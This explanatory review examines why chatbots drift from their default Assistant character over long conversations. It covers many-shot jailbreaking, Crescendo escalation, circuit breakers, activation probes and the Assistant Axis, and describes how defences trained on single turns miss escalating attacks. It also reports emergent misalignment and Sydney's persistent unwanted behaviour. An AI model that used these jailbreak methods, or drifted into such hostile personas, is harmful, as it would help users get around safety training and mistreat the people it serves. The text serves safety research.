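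Some effects of training are also hard to explain without characters. When developers train a model to put security flaws into code without telling the user, it can start expressing a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of person would write such code unasked, and they answer that it could well be a malicious one. If the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, the same code no longer has this broad effect, because writing it is now consistent with being helpful. The effect of the training therefore depends on what the code implies about its author. However, these experiments change the model's weights, which a conversation does not do.

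### Whether any result could count against it

A more basic complaint is that the account can explain any outcome. If a chatbot stays hostile, the deviant character has most of the probability. If it recovers, perhaps the speaker was the Assistant behaving out of character, and if it then relapses, the deviant was only pretending to recover. Nardo conceded a mathematical version of this problem. A model's predictions can be divided among speakers in more than one way, which may make the theory "ill-defined, arbitrary, or trivial".

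The change in the tenant's chatbot can be described in two ways. Either probability shifts from a trusting speaker to a suspicious one, or a single speaker starts out trusting and becomes suspicious. Both descriptions can give every possible reply exactly the same probability, in which case no transcript could show which is right. To test the view that a conversation is evidence about who is speaking, researchers have to specify the possible speakers in advance and then use the view to predict something new.

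In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on sets of 1,000 questions asking whether a given statement was something the model would say. Each set matched a persona, such as a psychopath, a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. The researchers filled the context with up to 128 questions already answered in character, then measured the probability that the model would answer the next one in character too.

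Taking logarithms turns the multiplications in Bayes' rule into a sum:

log odds on the persona = log prior odds + log evidence from the examples

When the log odds climb steadily, the probability follows an S-shaped curve. It barely moves at first, then rises sharply around 50% and flattens near its maximum. The worked example goes from 1% to 50% to 99% in two steps. Bigelow and colleagues found such curves for their personas. They then steered the model by adding a persona's direction to its activations. In their theory, steering changes only the prior odds, so it should shift the curve left or right without changing how the examples add up. They fitted their equation to the model's answers at some steering strengths and used it to predict the answers at others. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98.

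The account could have failed this test, because steering might have changed how much each example counted. The data fit a modified form of Bayes' rule, though. In the simplest form, independent examples each add the same amount to the log odds, but in these models later examples add less than earlier ones, following a power law already known from many-shot prompting. Bigelow and colleagues estimated the rate of this decline from the data. If good replies after a hostile one lost force in the same way, recovery would take more than 44 of them.

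The experiment was also much simpler than a conversation like Roose's. The experimenters supplied all the earlier answers, the answers all pointed towards one persona, and each was a single word.

A good fit does not show that the model is inferring a speaker, because the mathematics is also compatible with the simpler view that the model picks up a pattern from examples. Bigelow and colleagues applied the same approach to a task with no character in it, in which the model had to label financial sentences as positive, neutral or negative after seeing examples with the labels switched around. The "concept" that gains weight in their equation can therefore be a rule about labels as well as a character such as a psychopath.

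Hostile text written at a user's request could help distinguish the two views. If a user asks for a villain's speech, the Assistant would write it about as readily as a deviant character would, so the speech is almost no evidence of who is speaking. On the speaker view, ten such speeches should affect the next ordinary reply much less than ten unprovoked insults would. A model that only continues a pattern of hostile text would not have this reason to treat them differently.

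## The view that it is ordinary learning from examples: many-shot prompting

In April 2024, Cem Anil and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that bad behaviour earlier in a context can lead to more of it through in-context learning. A model that reads a few English words with their French translations will usually translate the next one. In the same way, if the context contains enough replies in which an assistant insults people or explains crimes, the model learns that this is the task and continues it, without having to infer who is speaking.

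### Experiments on the models of 2023

In many-shot prompting, Anil and colleagues fill the context with dozens or hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant behaves in ways its developer did not intend, then ask a new question. The method became practical during 2023, when the longest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million. They tested it on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all 2023 models that newer ones have long since replaced.

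A separate model without safety training wrote the examples, and the team put them in random order. The context therefore had no plot, growing intimacy or gradual escalation, unlike Roose's session with Bing. This makes the experiments a cleaner test of whether the amount of bad behaviour in the context matters by itself.

The first set of tests used harmful requests in four areas. Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers at these rates:

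| Examples in the context | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 64 | 14% | 37% | 33% | 31% |
| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

The team reported that the method did not work at all with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. "Consistently" is a little strong for these requests, since the model still avoided a harmful answer in 27% to 61% of cases at 205 examples. But the rates of harmful answers had not levelled off, even in contexts of nearly 70,000 tokens. Other members of the team repeated the experiment with separate code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. With 128 examples, they succeeded on 31% of the requests, compared with 2% for the best of the other techniques that HarmBench's creators had tried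 on Claude 2.0.

The second set of tests, which bears more directly on character, used yes-or-no questions that assess traits such as psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. After about 128 examples of malevolent answers, every model tested gave the malevolent answer to a new question nearly every time.

In the third set of examples, users asked harmless questions, for instance about Cantonese opera, and the assistant replied with abuse. Claude 2.0 was insulting in more than half of its own replies after about eight examples, and in more than 90% after about 256. Of the three tests, this one most resembles the Sydney episode, because the user asks for nothing improper and the assistant is hostile anyway. Eight hostile replies could easily fit into an ordinary conversation.

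### The power law

Because harmful replies are rare at first, Anil and colleagues also tracked the negative log-probability of particular ones, which falls as a reply becomes more likely. In all three sets of tests, its average followed a power law:

−E[log P(harmful reply | n examples)] = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples and E is an average over many questions. C sets how unlikely the harmful reply is when there are few examples. The exponent α sets how quickly further examples make it more likely. K is a floor that the curve approaches but never goes below.

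Suppose C is 10, α is 0.5 and K is 0. With 4 examples, the negative log-probability is 10/√4, or 5, so the probability of the harmful reply is e^(−5), or about 0.7%. The probability rises to about 37% with 100 examples and about 61% with 400. Each fourfold increase in the number of examples halves the negative log-probability. Additional examples always lower it further, but each lowers it by less than the one before.

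A positive K would cap the effect. If K were 2, the probability could never exceed e^(−2), or about 14%. A long context can therefore bring out a behaviour almost every time only if K is close to zero, and one can estimate K well only from very long contexts.

### Why more training only delayed the effect

If K is 0, the law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. C sets the line's intercept and α sets its slope. Anil and colleagues tracked both during post-training. Training on good replies and reinforcement learning, which rewards them, both raised the line, so a harmful reply became less likely at any given number of examples, but neither made the line less steep.

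The difference matters a lot in long contexts. The following table extends the illustration to two safer models, one with C doubled and the other with α halved.

| Model | Chance of the harmful reply after 1 example | Examples needed for 37% | Examples needed for 61% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (C = 10, α = 0.5) | 45 in a million | 100 | 400 |
| Doubled C (C = 20, α = 0.5) | 2 in a billion | 400 | 1,600 |
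| Halved exponent (C = 10, α = 0.25) | 45 in a million | 10,000 | 160,000 |

In a short test, the model with the doubled C looks more than 20,000 times safer than the original, but four times as many examples will produce the same result as in the original. That protection does not last when context windows can grow a thousandfold in a year. The model with the halved exponent looks no safer than the original in a short test, but it takes far more examples to produce the same result.

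The team also trained a model directly against the problem, using contexts with up to ten bad examples followed by a good reply, then tested it on contexts with up to 30. Again the line moved up and kept its slope. After enough of this training, examples of good behaviour no longer made good replies more likely, probably because good replies were already likely, but examples of bad behaviour still made bad replies more likely.

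Larger models needed fewer examples. Within the Claude 2.0 family, the exponent α rose with model size. In the illustration, raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts the number of examples needed for 37% from 100 to about 46. Anil and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at learning from context, but their appendix contains mixed evidence. In an older family of models, a formula in which size affected only a constant term, not the exponent, fitted well on two harmless question-answering tasks but failed on the psychopathy questions. Larger models may therefore learn faster on some tasks and only start from a better position on others.

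### A short warning against 205 examples

Changes to the prompt worked better than training. Anil and colleagues tried two on Claude 2.0 with 205 harmful examples in the context. Adding 20 examples of refusals at the start lowered the rate of harmful replies about deception only slightly, from 61% to 54%. Adding a short warning before the examples and another after the question lowered it to 2%. Anil and colleagues did not test how much the warnings would interfere with ordinary use.

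A simple version of the view, in which examples just add up, has trouble explaining this result. It correctly predicts that twenty refusals among 225 examples would have little effect. But the warnings, which were a few sentences long and contained no examples, nearly cancelled the effect of 205 examples. The model could evidently still refuse. Ordinary learning from examples can still explain this, because instructions also tell a model which task to do and can outweigh a pattern. But then the number of bad replies in a context is a poor predictor of behaviour unless one also knows what else the context contains.

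Position may explain part of the difference, since the refusals came before the harmful examples and the second warning came after them. The experiment doesn't show how much each warning contributed.

### Evidence that the model needs no character

The strongest support for the view comes from tasks unrelated to safety. Anil and colleagues gave the pretrained model underlying Claude 2.0 growing numbers of worked examples from six sets of questions on subjects such as trivia, logic and common sense. The negative log-probability of the right answer also followed power laws in the number of examples. A model that gets better at trivia as it sees more examples has not adopted a new personality, so a similar curve for insults is no reason to think the model has adopted one.

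Anil and colleagues also showed how such a curve could arise inside a network. In their simplified model, the network condenses each example into a list of numbers, and one component averages these lists. The average becomes less noisy as examples accumulate, and the expected probability of the harmful reply approaches a fixed limit, with the remaining gap proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. The mechanism does not include any representation of a speaker. They left the question of whether real models use it to later work.

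*Polynomial Regression as a Task for Understanding In-context Learning* (2024) studies a still simpler case, in which a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, predicts points on curves. The researchers fine-tuned it never to predict a value above a certain ceiling, then filled its context with points above that ceiling. The more of these points the context contained, the more often the network exceeded the ceiling too. Its training wore off in much the same way even though it outputs only numbers and has no Assistant persona to lose.

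These results show that this kind of curve can arise without a change of character. They don't rule out such a change, because inference about a speaker can produce nearly the same curve. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) derived an equation from Bayesian updating, in which each example shifts weight between possible tasks, and fitted it to seven open models. Its average error was about 16.3% of the average probability, compared with 16.8% for the power law, a difference that was not statistically significant. In small models trained on artificial data, the Bayesian equation did best at predicting the rest of the curve after being fitted to the first 5%, with an error of 4.9% against 6.2%. They conclude that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but do not prove it.

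Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training and reached the same conclusion about training as the Anthropic team. Post-training had lowered the starting weight on unsafe behaviour, but with enough examples the weight still climbed until it levelled off near its maximum. This may not hold for all training, because in their small artificial models, a method that contrasts preferred outputs with rejected ones also changed the models' knowledge of each task.

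### What diverse examples carry over

The effect can spread to new topics, which is the main evidence against mere copying. Anil and colleagues asked Claude 2.0 for help with deception after showing it harmful examples on other subjects. Examples about discrimination alone had no effect, but examples drawn from every category except deception worked as well as examples of deception. In most of the other categories, mixed examples from outside the topic worked less well than examples on the topic, but their effect still grew steadily as more were added.

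An ordinary learner would produce this pattern, though one can also read it as the model acquiring a general disposition to do harm, which is close to saying that it has taken on a deviant persona. Examples that are all about discrimination fit the rule "answer questions about discrimination" just as well as the rule "answer everything". Examples from several areas rule out the narrow rule and leave the broad one.

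The broad rule also describes very little of a character, since an assistant can answer every request politely and have no hostile aims. To show that the examples had produced a persona, one would need to find traits that the examples did not contain, such as a greater willingness to lie after reading a hundred insults. The personality tests do not settle this, because the examples and the final question generally came from the same questionnaire. A score near 100% for psychopathy shows that the model can fill in the questionnaire as a psychopath would, but not that it would treat the next user badly. In emergent misalignment, the model does develop traits that were not in the examples, but there the developers change its weights.

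A comparison between two of the tests points weakly the other way. The insults took hold after about eight examples, while compliance with harmful requests passed 50% only after 128 or more in each of the four areas. One would expect this difference if the model is inferring who is speaking, because unprovoked abuse is stronger evidence of a hostile speaker than compliance with a request is. A more mundane explanation is that post-training probably concentrates on harmful requests and may leave a model less prepared for a context full of abusive answers to questions about opera.

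Another result shows that models do track speakers in some sense. Anil and colleagues replaced the usual user and assistant labels with unrelated words. Over the first few exchanges, the model's activations at those words came to resemble its activations at the ordinary labels. The model had inferred each speaker's role in the dialogue from context alone, but that is much less than inferring each speaker's character.

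### Defences since 2024

Anil and colleagues warned that if one mechanism underlies both harmful and harmless learning from examples, it may be hard to block the first without damaging the second. Ackerman and Panickssery reported a more hopeful result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, mixing ordinary conversations with contexts full of bad replies that ended in a good one. With 48 insulting examples in the context, the original model replied appropriately in only 3% to 4% of cases, and the fine-tuned model in 97% to 100%. Adding more bad examples had much less effect on the fine-tuned model, and in several tests had none. The fine-tuned model still learned a harmless number task from examples as well as before, and it refused fewer innocent requests.

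Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the contrast with the earlier study to their training data, which included bad examples with unfamiliar speaker labels. The range of lengths may also matter. The Anthropic team trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to 30, so its longer tests had more examples than any training prompt. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 65 insults or 49 harmful answers and tested on up to 48. Their result shows that the training carries over to new questions, including two collections of harmful requests that they had kept out of training, but it is weaker evidence about longer contexts. For one collection, they projected that the fine-tuned model would begin to fail at about 256 examples, which would take up four times as much text as the model can read.

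They also tried to change whether the model treated the bad replies as its own by steering it with directions associated with its own text, the user or the assistant. The steering either was too weak to help or also disrupted the model's ordinary use of context. These results don't support the idea that the effect depends on the model mistaking the bad replies for its own, but the steering may have been too crude to test it.

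More recently, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tracked how a model's activations for a single harmful question changed when it followed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples, using two open models. With one example, the activations lay among those for harmful questions, and the model refused. As examples were added, the activations moved step by step towards those for harmless questions, and at 16 they were well inside that region. The researchers describe this as a temporary form of fine-tuning, in which each example pushes the activations in roughly the direction that training on it would.

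This drift fits the view that examples accumulate. It also differs from the change the persona account describes, because the scale runs from harmful questions to harmless ones and does not separate the Assistant from other characters. The model may have come to treat the question as acceptable to answer. The fine-tuning comparison is only an approximation, and its equation averages the examples' effects instead of adding them, so it does not by itself explain why sixteen similar examples move the activations further than one.

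Chen and colleagues report that adding one fixed example of a refusal after the user's question substantially reduced the success of many-shot prompting while preserving the model's usefulness. They theorize that the refusal pulls the question's activations back, but models of this kind process text from left to right, so later text cannot alter the activations at earlier words. The method more likely works because a refusal is the last thing the model processes before it replies. That would also fit the weak effect of the Anthropic team's 20 refusals, which came before all the harmful examples.

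Developers now report some results on long interactions in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) credits new training techniques with making the model significantly harder to talk out of its safety training than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer sequences of steps. A gain over an earlier model does not show whether the slope has flattened, because raising C also produces a gain. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes its behaviour over several turns as in line with Opus 4.8, and the card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that it did about as well as Mythos 5. For both Anthropic models, safety instructions in the system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests. With Opus 5 they helped in conversations of several turns as well as with single requests, so short instructions remain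 useful in current models.

### From a block of examples to a conversation

Anil and colleagues mention Sydney as a case of a model's behaviour drifting in a long conversation, but in their own experiments they supplied the bad examples all at once. The basic method needs a programmer's access to the model, because ordinary chat applications do not let users insert an invented history. In an ordinary conversation, the model has to produce the bad replies itself before it can learn from them.

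That can take a long time. In the first illustration, a model with four bad replies in its context has a 0.7% chance of producing another on the next turn, so it would need about 150 turns on average to produce the fifth. Each bad reply makes the next more likely, so the process speeds up, but reaching 20 would still take about 550 turns. This calculation assumes that the ordinary replies in between have no effect. If they count as examples of good behaviour, the process could take even longer or never start.

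Hostility could build up much faster if the model responded to examples as Claude 2.0 did in the insult test, where eight were enough to make more than half of the replies insulting. A user who provoked the first few hostile replies would also remove most of the delay. The power law therefore makes it plausible for a deviant persona to deepen within an ordinary conversation, but the speed would depend mostly on what caused the first few bad replies and how much ordinary conversation surrounded them.

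## The view that gradual escalation hides harm and changes no character: Crescendo

In Crescendo, the user moves from harmless requests to harmful ones in small steps, each building on the model's previous reply. Unlike many-shot prompting, it needs no openly bad replies in the context. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) introduced the technique in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* and reported high success rates on the main chatbots of the time, including ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's chatbot and Meta's Llama models. In the version presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, they add that an automated form outperformed other leading techniques by 29% to 61% on GPT-4 and by 49% to 71% on Gemini Pro.

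Crescendo is more like an ordinary conversation than many-shot prompting is, because the model writes all of its own replies and the user needs only a chat window. It can look like a character slowly going bad, since the early replies are helpful and the final ones are harmful. Researchers at Microsoft, including two of Crescendo's inventors, examined the model's activations and explained the change differently.

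### The same reply with more or less history

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, and a version of it with an added defence. They first trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, on data from 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless exchanges, each with one request and one reply. The probe labels every token of a reply as harmful or harmless, and it was right for at least 99.7% of the tokens held out of training.

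They then took five successful Crescendo conversations and kept the final, harmful reply of each one fixed, word for word. They ran the model on that reply with only the last turn in context, then with the last two turns, and so on back to the start of the conversation. A model's activations at a word depend on all the text before it, so the same reply can produce different activations after different histories. For each length of history, the researchers computed:

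harmful share = tokens of the final reply that the probe labels harmful ÷ all tokens of the final reply

If the probe labels 150 tokens of a 200-token reply as harmful, for example, the share is 75%.

The harmful share tended to fall as the researchers restored earlier turns, with or without the added defence. The drop was usually sharpest from one turn to two, though one of the five conversations, about firearms, did not fit this pattern. With the whole conversation in context, the activations for the harmful reply were closer to those for harmless text than for harmful text. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a blunt request for the same thing, the harmful share of the same reply rose considerably.

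Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that because no single message in the conversation is openly harmful, the model's activations stay in the region typical of harmless text and the model complies. On their account, the context contains everything needed to write the harmful reply by the last turn, but the model still represents that reply as harmless.

### A helpful Assistant that misses the harm

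This explanation does not require a deviant persona. Most of the replies in a Crescendo conversation are ones the Assistant would ordinarily give, so they are hardly evidence of a deviant speaker. The last reply is harmful, but on this account it comes from the same obliging Assistant, which no longer recognizes the harm.

Work on the Assistant Axis, a direction in a model's activations that measures how close it is to the Assistant, gives this account some indirect support. Lu and colleagues found that requests for bounded tasks and how-to explanations kept models close to the Assistant, whereas emotional disclosures and demands for self-reflection moved them away. A Crescendo conversation that consists of practical questions should therefore keep the model near the Assistant, even as its answers become dangerous.

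If the conversation had instead brought out a character that wanted to do harm, one might expect the model to represent its reply as harmful and write it anyway. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found something like this with attacks that use a single message. They measured a harmfulness signal and a refusal signal, each along its own direction in the model's activations. When a message asked the model to take on a persona, the refusal signal fell but the harmfulness signal stayed high. The harmfulness signal did fall when a message reworded a harmful request to disguise it. This suggests that researchers could distinguish a change of character from hidden harm by measuring both signals.

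Chua and colleagues also found that even when the reworded request did not register as harmful, the harmfulness signal became strong as soon as the model began its reply. This is harder to reconcile with the Crescendo study, in which Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the reply itself looked harmless. Chua and colleagues did not include Crescendo in this analysis, so a gradual conversation may hide harm more thoroughly than rewording does. The two teams may also have measured different things, since one averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of a reply and the other classified every token separately.

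Bullwinkel and colleagues measured harm but not character. A more direct test of character would be to ask the model something unrelated after the final reply, such as how to settle a quarrel between friends, and compare its answer with one given after an equally long harmless conversation. The advice should differ if the model has taken on a deviant persona, but not if the Assistant merely missed the harm.

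The account also covers only part of what people mean by a chatbot going bad. It explains why a model answers a request it should refuse, but not why Sydney kept declaring its love to Roose after he asked it to stop, since he wasn't trying to get those replies by hiding what he wanted. Still, if the account is right, safety training can fail over a conversation without any change in the model's character.

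### Why a defence trained on single turns failed

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the defence added to the second version of Llama. Most safety training teaches a model to refuse. Circuit breakers are meant to stop it from completing a harmful reply even after an attack has got past the refusal. The team fine-tuned the model to make its activations on harmful replies orthogonal to the original model's, so that the two no longer pointed in similar directions. They also trained it to keep its activations on ordinary conversations and appropriate refusals unchanged. When the altered model begins to write something harmful, the changed activations disrupt the reply, sometimes turning it into nonsense.

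Circuit breakers worked well against attacks not used in their training. Across ten tests, one of which was a direct request, they cut the average attack success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct by nine-tenths, from 38.1% to 3.8%. But when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran automated Crescendo conversations against the same defended model, 54.2% succeeded, compared with 64.2% on the undefended one, a reduction of less than a sixth.

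The probe results suggest why the breakers do not trip on Crescendo. The breakers respond to activations like those of the harmful replies in their training data, all of which came from single exchanges. At the end of a Crescendo conversation, the activations look more like those of the ordinary conversations that the training left alone. These results are not quite independent confirmation of the hidden-harm account, because Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their probe on the same two sets of text that Zou and colleagues used to build the breakers. In the defended model, the probe and the breakers could therefore miss the same harmful content.

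The gap between 3.8% and 54.2% also overstates the difference between single and multiple turns. The two studies used different harmful requests and different ways of judging success. Each automated Crescendo conversation had up to ten turns and could back up and try again up to ten times. The automated judge's verdicts did not always match the researchers' own, so they ran the five conversations for the probe study by hand. The comparison between 64.2% and 54.2% is fairer because both figures come from the same setup.

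Circuit breakers can work better against gradual escalation if their training data includes it. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the Assistant Axis, added multi-turn conversations to the training data for circuit breakers and then measured how often Crescendo succeeded.

| Test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Success without circuit breakers | Success with circuit breakers |
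|---|---|---|
| Ten tests without gradual escalation (average) | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| Crescendo, breakers trained on single turns | 64.2% | 54.2% |
| Crescendo, breakers trained on several turns as well | 34% | 10% |

The attack succeeded against the undefended model 64.2% of the time in one study and 34% in the other, so these rates depend heavily on the set-up. Still, the fall from 34% to 10% is proportionally much larger than the fall from 64.2% to 54.2%, and the team saw similar gains on two other small models. This suggests that the original failure came from the coverage of the training data and that the method itself can handle conversations.

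But the retrained model refused 23.6% of the harmless requests in one test, up from 6.8%, probably because some innocent questions about dangerous subjects produce activations close to those of harmful ones. The team's own refinement, which pushes these two groups apart during training, also held Crescendo to 10% and refused only 8.4% of the harmless requests in that test. On another test, though, it roughly doubled needless refusals, from 13.7% to 28.7%.

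### Whether the probe lost the harm or the model did

A probe can miss harm that is present in a model's activations. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may have picked up some other difference between its training data and the Crescendo conversations. Its near-perfect test accuracy does little to rule this out, because the test tokens, like the training tokens, came from single exchanges. They also split the data at random by token, so tokens from one reply could appear in both sets, which would inflate the accuracy.

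Probes can fail badly on unfamiliar inputs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. When they hid such requests in very long inputs, mostly computer code, a simple probe trained on shorter inputs missed 99.1% of them and a more elaborate one missed 87.9%. After training on long inputs, the elaborate probe missed only 1.3%. The model's activations already contained the necessary information, but the earlier probes had not learned to find it.

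Those inputs were far longer than a Crescendo conversation, at up to about a million tokens. The simple probe also averaged its score over the whole input, so the code could dilute the signal from a short harmful request. Bullwinkel and colleagues' probe read only the final reply and judged each token separately, which protects it from that dilution. Google's tests on conversations that escalated over several turns are a closer comparison. In those tests, the elaborate probe missed 35.9% of attacks, compared with 10.0% for short single requests, even though its training had included escalating conversations. Training on long inputs lowered the figure only to 29.3%. Escalating attacks are therefore hard for probes to detect even when length is not the main problem.

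An extra turn does not necessarily hide harm. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a detector that reads a refusal-related signal in a model's activations. It flagged 93.0% of openly harmful requests when they came alone and 89.5% when they followed a harmless question on the same topic and its answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues usually saw their sharpest drop after adding just one turn, so length alone is unlikely to explain that drop. But the comparison is loose, since the detector read a different signal and the last request in the *ALTSTEER* test was openly harmful.

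The drop may have a simpler cause. The last message in a Crescendo conversation often makes little sense alone because it refers back to earlier replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues restored the turns in reverse order, so part of the change from one turn to two could come from turning a fragment into a coherent exchange. They also compared how the model represents one finished reply with different amounts of history, rather than tracking its activations as the conversation unfolds.

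"Harmless" activations may show only that the model is treating a request as acceptable to answer, either because it has missed the harm or because it has learned from the context to comply. Chen and colleagues saw a similar drift towards the harmless region in their many-shot experiments, where nothing disguised the harm. All five of Bullwinkel and colleagues' conversations succeeded, so their study cannot show whether the replies in failed attempts would have looked different.

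### Later studies of escalating conversations

Husieva and Alvarez (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*. They conclude that Crescendo and two other methods of escalation do not work by hiding harm. They studied the attacks on three small models from different developers, using the activations at the end of each user message rather than the reply. They measured how well a direction in those activations separated harmful conversations from harmless ones. The separation generally improved as conversations went on. It was also best when the model had the full conversation in context, and usually worse when it had only the latest message.

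They also looked for a direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones, and found that it was only weakly aligned with the direction for harmfulness. A model could therefore represent a conversation as harmful and still not refuse. On this reading, the Assistant still recognizes the harm, but that information does not reach the part of the model that controls refusal.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Husieva and Alvarez got their clearest separation from a direction derived from whole conversations, while Bullwinkel and colleagues used a probe trained only on single exchanges. The information about harm could be present in a form that both the single-turn probe and the circuit breakers miss. Husieva and Alvarez also note that their result may reflect what the users wrote, since later messages in an attack may state the harmful aim more explicitly.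 That would make the messages easier to separate whether or not the model represented that aim as harmful. Their evidence is correlational, because nobody altered the activations to see whether the model would then refuse. *GRAF* (2025) gives some support to Bullwinkel and colleagues, reporting that the activations for harmful requests moved slightly closer to those for harmless ones as the history grew.

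Husieva and Alvarez's study extends the work to other model families, but all its models date from 2024. Evidence on newer models comes mainly from their behaviour. For *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) generated 7,525 Crescendo conversations with four open models, two of them from 2025, and an automated judge scored the attack as successful in 69.6% of the conversations. Successful attacks took 3.3 turns on average, while failures generally ran to the limit of eight. Because conversations ended once the attack had worked, the higher success rate among short ones does not show that length made the models safer. The low average also means that Crescendo does not depend on very long conversations.

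Extra turns can also make a user's intentions easier to recognise. Sheoran and Hao (2026), in *MultiTurnPSB*, had a simulated user press two 2025 models for unsafe medical advice, starting from the same 466 questions. The models began at about the same level and then moved in opposite directions:

| Share of unsafe replies | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
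| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

Claude pointed out the manipulation in 0.9% of its first replies and 38.8% of its fourth. The accumulating context seems to have worked as a warning for one model and not for the other, so a longer conversation does not have a fixed effect on safety. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), a small pilot with three newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, likewise found that four of 15 attacks succeeded, all in the first two rounds, and that the models mostly settled into refusing after that. But the simulated users in both studies often pressed openly for what they wanted, which is easier for a model to notice than Crescendo's gradual escalation.

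## The view that the default character is only loosely held

Crescendo needs a user who wants something the model should refuse. In January 2026, Lu and colleagues argued that a model can leave the Assistant persona without such a user. In their view, post-training moves a model to the Assistant's place among the many characters it can play but "only loosely tethers" it there, and ordinary conversation about certain subjects can pull it away. On this account, the model can gradually drift from the default even if the context contains no bad examples, disguised requests or hostile replies. To test this, they first needed a way to measure how far a reply is from the Assistant.

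### A map of 275 characters

The team worked with three openly released models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they wrote 275 roles, ranging from editors and consultants to ghosts and hive minds, and five system prompts for each. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. They asked every question under each of the five prompts, which gave 1,200 replies per role, and collected each model's replies to the same questions in its default character.

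A second language model judged whether each reply played the role fully, played it partly while still identifying as an AI, or did not play it. The team discarded the replies that did not play the role. For each role, they averaged the activations at a middle layer of the network, once over the replies that played it fully and once over those that played it partly, leaving out any group with fewer than ten replies. Each average is a role vector, a list of thousands of numbers that represents one character. Each of the three models yielded between 377 and 463 role vectors.

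The team then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the vectors differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for as much of the remaining difference as possible, and so on. They call the space defined by these directions persona space. Four directions accounted for 70% of the differences between roles in Gemma, compared with eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

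The first direction was much the same in all three models, with bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the consultants' end. It was 0.03 from the edge, on a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1. On the next nine directions, it was 0.27 to 0.50 from the edge.

The first direction need not have this meaning in every model, and in the older Llama 3.1 70B it did not clearly separate the Assistant from other roles. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis by subtraction:

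Assistant Axis = mean activation of the default Assistant − mean of the role vectors

They used only the vectors for fully played roles. The axis and the first direction were similar but not identical. Their cosine similarity was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model, on a scale where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

A reply's position on the axis is its projection, which one computes by multiplying the reply's average activation by the axis, number by number, and adding up the results. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with the Assistant at (6, 2) and the average role at (2, 5). The axis would be (4, −3), or (0.8, −0.6) once scaled to a length of 1. The Assistant would then score 0.8 × 6 − 0.6 × 2 = 3.6, and the average role would score −1.4. A reply at (5, 3) would score 2.2, a modest move away from the Assistant. A reply at (2,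 −1) would also score 2.2, though it is far from the first reply. The projection measures only differences along the axis, so an angel and a demon can be equally far from the Assistant along it.

Persona space as a whole also accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in model activations across 18,777 replies from ordinary chats. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the replies.

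### Pushing a model along the axis

The team steered the models along the axis in both directions to test whether a model's position affects its behaviour, which the map alone does not show. They chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which the models usually played while still describing themselves as AI. Then they asked the models questions such as "Who are you?" and "What is your name?"

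Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to adopt the role as their own identity. Qwen, playing a debugger, normally gave its name as Qwen. With some steering, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With more, it called itself C-17 and wrote that it prayed "to the god of the code". Qwen tended to invent human lives, Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman identities, and Llama did both about equally. Llama sometimes gave itself a human name even without steering.

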